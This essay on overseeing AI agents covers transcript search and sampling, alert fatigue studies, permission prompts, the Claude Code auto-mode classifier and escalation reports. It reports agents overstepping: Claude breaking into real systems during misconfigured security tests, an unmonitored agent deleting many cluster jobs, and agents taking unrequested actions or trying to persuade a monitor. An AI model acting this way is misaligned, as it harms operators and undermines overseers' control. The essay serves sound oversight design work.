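Sampling more where mistakes would do more harm is sensible if the company correctly identifies where that is. According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk all happened in the traffic sampled at a 0.2% rate. After further filtering, about 50 cases a week reach human reviewers.

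A targeted search works much better for rare events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had given the tests internet access they should not have had. The search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

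The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If each incident occupied a single transcript, people reading at random would have had to read about 254 million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident.

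The search was possible because the company knew by then what to look for. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) described a tool called Docent that can help with this kind of search. A user describes a behaviour in ordinary words, and the tool turns the description into detailed criteria and applies them to many transcripts. Experts can correct the criteria, which is useful because people disagree about what counts as, say, sycophancy. But someone still has to think of the behaviour. Reading transcripts at random can suggest what to search for if the problem is common enough to turn up.

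Reading random requests can also miss a click farm, even when its requests are very common. Each one can look harmless, so an overseer could read 300 of them without noticing the click farm. She should instead sample whole accounts and read enough of each to see a pattern. Similarly, someone checking a team of agents should sometimes read everything the team wrote in one day, rather than single messages from many days.

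Searching and sampling cannot find activity that leaves no record. In another incident Anthropic reported, agents ran on a sensitive computer cluster outside the company's automated monitoring, and one deleted many jobs. The company found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. A dashboard that shows "0 incidents" should therefore show how much of the activity it covers, for example "0 incidents in 9,400 monitored sessions; 600 sessions not monitored".

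## What should an alert or escalation report say?

Overseers choose when to look at a dashboard, but an alert interrupts them. An escalation report also interrupts someone, usually a manager. Both readers need to know quickly what to do. Whether they pay attention at all depends partly on how many useless alerts they have already received.

### When most alarms don't matter

*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) examined how nurses in a children's hospital respond to bedside monitors. The study filmed 551 hours of care, according to a trade-press summary, Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. During those hours 11,745 alarms sounded, about one every three minutes, and 50 called for action. The nurses took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond. They weren't necessarily careless, since a nurse who ran to every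 alarm would have had little time for anything else. But nurses who can't tell which alarms matter will also respond slowly to the 50 that do.

The usual name for this is alert fatigue, and researchers disagree about its cause. People may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times, or they may have too many alerts to sort the useful ones from the rest. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared these explanations using records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The records covered about 1.3 million reminders, for example that a patient was due for a vaccine. They found that:

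- with each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them
- with each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient, acceptance fell by 10%
- clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders
- acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline over time

This suggests that clinicians had too many uninformative reminders, not that they got used to them. But six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate to a new alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

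If extra reminders cause the 30% drop, adding one can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. With *n* reminders per visit, that total is proportional to *n* × 0.7ⁿ, which is 0.98 for two reminders, 1.03 for three, 0.96 for four and 0.84 for five. Adding a fourth reminder would therefore lose more acceptances among the other three than it gained. The median clinician received 3.2 per visit. But the study compared clinicians with different patients, so something other than the number of reminders may explain part of the drop.

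The timing of an alert also matters. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. An agent's overseer would probably also dismiss a warning about backups if it appeared when she logged in instead of just before a deletion.

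### Yes-or-no alarms and graded alarms

Designers often make alarms sensitive enough to miss almost no problems. Most of the alerts may then be false, and people start to ignore them. In 1988, Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed alarms that also indicate how likely a real problem is. In their experiment, people monitored a set of numbers while doing a tracking task, and these alarms could help them divide their attention without adding to their load.

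A later experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey compared a red alarm that was right 43% of the time with a graded system that split the same alerts into red alarms, right 88% of the time, and yellow warnings, right 29% of the time. When there was only one kind of alarm, people responded to about 70% of the alarms. With the graded system, they responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings.

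The graded system reduced the effort people wasted on false alerts, but it doesn't seem to have helped them catch more problems. If people were as likely to respond to true alerts as to false ones of the same colour, they dealt with about 64% of the flagged problems under the graded system, compared with 70% under the plain one.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, then tested whether a further grade would help. In their simulated chemical plant, 44 students did sums while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of them bad. For each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with nothing to go on but the alert. The last two columns below are calculated from their average responses:

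| Alarm system | Alerts, and share that were right | Alerts answered | Bad containers missed | Good containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 68 red (43%) | 38 | 14 | 22 |
| Two kinds of alert | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow | 12 | 10 |
| Three kinds of alert | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow | 10 | 9 |

People made significantly fewer wrong decisions with each added grade. Again, they reliably made fewer unnecessary repairs, but the difference in misses was not statistically significant.

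The rules of the game encouraged this. Students lost two points for either a miss or an unnecessary repair, so it made sense to ignore any alert that was more likely to be false than true. If a miss were ten times as bad as an unnecessary repair, they should have answered every alert that had more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right, including the yellow ones. People may read the same colour differently, as "probably nothing" or "check this", so a designer should put the response on the alert itself, such as "Stop the agent now" or "Read today".

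The students almost completely ignored yellow alerts when there were also amber ones, which in effect turned three kinds of alert back into a yes-or-no alarm with a stricter threshold. A designer could set that threshold from the start. An alarm that sounded only for the red and amber cases would sound 34 times and miss seven of the 30 bad containers, compared with one for the lenient alarm. But people responded to only 38 of the lenient alarm's 68 alerts, so they missed 14 bad containers in all. They would do better with the stricter alarm if they answered at least 71% of its alerts, and the students answered 82% of the red and amber ones.

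In *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020) found that people missed the fewest problems with a strict yes-or-no alarm, even though the alarm itself missed more problems. They suggest three kinds of alert as a compromise for designers who don't want an alarm that stays silent in some real emergencies.

Results from other settings are mixed. *Fault diagnosis with multi state alarms* (2012) found that people in a simulated nuclear control room recognised alarms and diagnosed faults better with three-state alarms than with two-state ones. But in cockpit experiments, Colcombe found that grading the alerts did not offset the harm frequent false alarms did to pilots' other tasks. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no advantage for graded alarms when they made it harder for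 people to check whether an alert was true.

For an agent's overseer, the alert threshold probably matters more than the number of colours. She can respond to a few alerts that are usually right, as long as something else, such as a daily review, covers the cases below the threshold.

### Permission prompts

A permission prompt is an alert that stops the agent until someone answers. Many prompts give the person little to judge. Some agents ask only "Allow this action?", and most show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The database agent could ask about the same deletion in any of these ways:

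| Prompt | What the approver can tell |
|---|---|
| "Allow this action?" | Nothing about the action |
| "Run python3 cleanup.py?" | The name of a script, but not what it does |
| "Run python3 cleanup.py? This may change production data." | That there is a risk, but not how large |
| "Permanently delete 300 accounts? There is no backup. You asked for accounts unused for two years, and 14 of these are newer." | What will change, that nobody can undo it, and how it goes beyond the request |

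*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, a person had approved an action from a prompt that didn't show its effects. In 80, the user had turned off prompts or otherwise approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. It also found that agents do things nobody asked for without breaking any access rule, which is why the last prompt includes its final sentence.

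Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't go with more caution either, since 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't.

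Developers who read the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without careful review, such as commands that delete data. Wu and colleagues suggest that these changes give people something concrete to check. However, the data are all self-reported, and people who read changes line by line may be more careful in general.

### What Anthropic found and changed

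Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people were careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% were harmful.

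A better test uses requests known to be dangerous. For the second post, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

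A classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, stopped 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, which would have raised the combined share to 89.6%.

These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers protecting their own files would probably be more careful. The drop after 50 prompts may also occur because people who click fastest get through the most prompts. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

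The post also compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker because users chose which mode to work in and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026)). It became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans on 14 August. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to approve actions again. People therefore see far fewer approval prompts, and the ones they see are more likely to matter. Anthropic still advises people to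 review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

The classifier's design is useful to anyone who writes alerts. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. When Anthropic added those explanations and the results of earlier actions, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped.

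The classifier missed 17% of the 52 real cases in an early test. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. People could make the same mistake, so a prompt should show the user's request beside the agent's planned action.

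### Approving a plan

Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of these rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, because users may just have preferred another approach. But a plan comes at a natural pause, and the user can compare it with the goal.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies for overseeing an agent, with 48 participants using live websites. The strategies differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's ability to stop or correct such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. The choice of strategy therefore affected how often people encountered a problem more reliably than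 it affected how well they dealt with it.

In interviews, whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. Someone who has agreed to "delete dormant accounts" may watch the agent select 300 of them and think it is just following the plan. A designer can help by having the system stop the run when the agent departs from the plan and report how it departed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted them to pause before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

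### The last line of a slide

An escalation report goes to someone who has seen none of the evidence. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had to judge whether the damage was dangerous. The shuttle broke up during its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

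The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, includes an analysis of one of the engineers' slides by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. The engineers had used a model called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam might have gone into the wing's protective tiles. This is how the slide presented the main facts:

| Position on the slide | Content | What a reader might conclude |
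|---|---|---|
| Title | "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" | Crater exaggerates damage, so the wing is probably fine |
| Middle | Foam can cause significant damage once it gets through a tile's coating | There is some risk |
| Last line | The foam measured 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests | Nothing, without doing the division |

The foam was 640 times as large as the pieces in the tests, so the tests behind the reassuring title were very weak evidence about this case. The engineers included this decisive fact, but in the least prominent place and without explaining what it meant. They also used "significant" or "significantly" five times for different things, including the gap between the flight and the tests.

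The mission's managers received only a spoken summary of the engineers' briefing, which concluded that the foam posed no threat to the flight's safety. The Board observed that as information moves up an organisation, "key explanations and supporting information is filtered out." A fact on the last line of a slide is easy to lose. The slide also contained no request, although engineers had been trying to get pictures of the wing from orbit. A better title would have been "Our tests can't show whether the wing is safe. We need pictures of it."

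That title might not have saved the crew. Managers had already stopped one attempt to get pictures, and the Board blamed NASA's culture and organisation as well as its slides. Also, the slide was about tiles, but the foam had hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing. A line listing what the engineers didn't know, starting with exactly where the foam had hit, might have drawn attention to this mismatch.

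### The fact Cruise left in a video

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had told officials about this. The firm's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. The most serious fact was missing, or hard to find, in each of these communications:

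| Communication | What Cruise presented | Where the dragging was |
|---|---|---|
| Statement to the press | Another driver hit the pedestrian, and the Cruise car braked hard | Missing |
| Video calls with officials | A video of the whole event, meant to speak for itself | In the video, but nobody mentioned it aloud |
| First written report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA | The collision with the pedestrian | Missing |

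Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that Cruise had not shown it the dragging, and suspended the company's permits on 24 October. Even with a perfect connection, officials would have had to notice the second movement for themselves and realise that the woman was still under the car.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive them. Cruise paid for the inquiry, so official findings are a useful check. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete crash reports. That November, in an agreement with the US Department of Justice, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

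Sharing the full record was therefore not enough. Officials could have heard a short sentence like "After stopping, our car drove on for about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath" over a bad connection and repeated it to someone else. The video would then have supported that sentence instead of replacing it.

### A better handover between doctors

Both cases show what can go wrong, but neither shows that a better format prevents harm. For that, there is good evidence from hospitals, where a doctor at the end of a shift has to tell the next one about each patient. I-PASS is a set order for doing this:

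| Letter | Part | What an agent's overseer might pass on |
|---|---|---|
| I | Illness severity | "Urgent: customers can see each other's data" |
| P | Patient summary | What the agent did, and what has happened since |
| A | Action list | Who has to do what, and by when |
| S | Situation awareness and contingency plans | "If another customer complains, close the merged accounts" |
| S | Synthesis by receiver | The manager repeats the main points and asks questions |

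Amy Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS in nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada, and published the results in 2014 as *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*. They compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the junior doctors started using it. Nurses looked for errors in the records and staff reports, and doctors classified what the nurses found without knowing which period each case came from.

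| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

Spoken handovers took no longer, at about two and a half minutes per patient. The third row is reassuring because unpreventable harm should also have fallen if the hospitals had just been treating healthier patients in the second period. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals without I-PASS over the same months, and errors fell significantly in only six of the nine hospitals that used it.

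The programme also included workshops, practice with feedback and a campaign to get staff to use it, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the five-part handover itself. A company that only gives its reviewers a form with five boxes should expect a smaller improvement.

The final part, in which the receiver repeats the main points, would have helped in both earlier cases. A manager summarising the Columbia briefing back to the engineers might have said that the tests showed the wing was safe, and the engineers could have objected. Officials on a call with Cruise might have said that the car hit the pedestrian and stopped, and Cruise could have corrected them.

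### A sample report

I-PASS specifies the order of the facts but not how much detail to include. Broniatowski advised intelligence analysts to give the bottom line and the precise details together. The Columbia slide gave the details without the right bottom line, and the managers' summary left out the details that undermined its conclusion.

Suppose a customer complains that she can see someone else's orders after the database agent's run. A reviewer finds that in 100 of the 1,200 merges the dates of birth don't match. She opens 20 of those at random and sees that 12 joined two different people. She could write to her manager, "The clean-up is complete and data quality is 98.7%, but some merges may need review." Every word would be true, and the manager would probably leave it until next week. Here is a more useful report, with the reviewer's links in square brackets:

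| Part | What the reviewer writes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision needed | Please approve restoring 100 merged records from last night's backup. | Judgement |
| Deadline | 18:00 today, when the system overwrites that backup. [Backup schedule] | Evidence |
| What happened | At 09:10 the agent merged 1,200 pairs of records with the same surname and address. In 100 pairs, the dates of birth differ. I checked 20 of these at random, and 12 had joined two different people. [Log entries for the 100 merges; the 20 I checked] | Evidence |
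| Likely size | About 60 wrong merges, and probably between 40 and 80. | Judgement, estimated from the 20 |
| What cannot be undone | One customer has already seen another's order history. [Complaint; access record] | Evidence |
| What is unknown | Whether other customers have seen someone else's data. Whether any of the other 1,100 merges are wrong, because nobody has checked them. | Evidence that the checks are missing |
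| Strongest contrary evidence | 8 of the 20 merges were correct, so restoring all 100 will bring back about 40 duplicates. It will also erase seven changes that customers have made since 09:10. [The seven changes] | Evidence, except for the estimate of 40 |
| Why I still recommend it | Staff can redo the merges and the seven changes tomorrow. After 18:00, we can't separate the customers reliably. | Judgement |
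| If I don't hear from you | At 17:30 I will save a copy of the backup, but I won't restore anything. | Planned action |

If the manager trusts the reviewer, she can decide from the first two rows. Otherwise, she can use the rest to check the recommendation. Her reply should repeat the decision, for example "Restore the 100 today, and check a sample of the other 1,100 tomorrow." If she writes "Fine, restore everything" instead, the reviewer can correct her before 1,100 duplicates come back.

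The last column separates two kinds of disagreement. If the manager doubts the 12 wrong merges, she can open the records and check, but she may reasonably weigh the seven lost changes differently from the reviewer. Without the column, the company's directors could end up treating "about 60 wrong merges" as an established fact.

Writers have the most reason to leave out the row on contrary evidence, because it weakens their case. Here it also shows the manager that it would be better to have someone check the remaining 80 doubtful merges before 18:00 and restore only the wrong ones. At a minute per merge, two people could finish in 40 minutes.

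No experiment has tested this exact form. A report with nine rows would be far too long for a permission prompt, where an approver with ten seconds needs to see the action, whether anyone can undo it and how it differs from what she asked for. Software can fill in much of the evidence from the log, as it does on a status page, but the report needs to name a person who will answer questions about the judgements.
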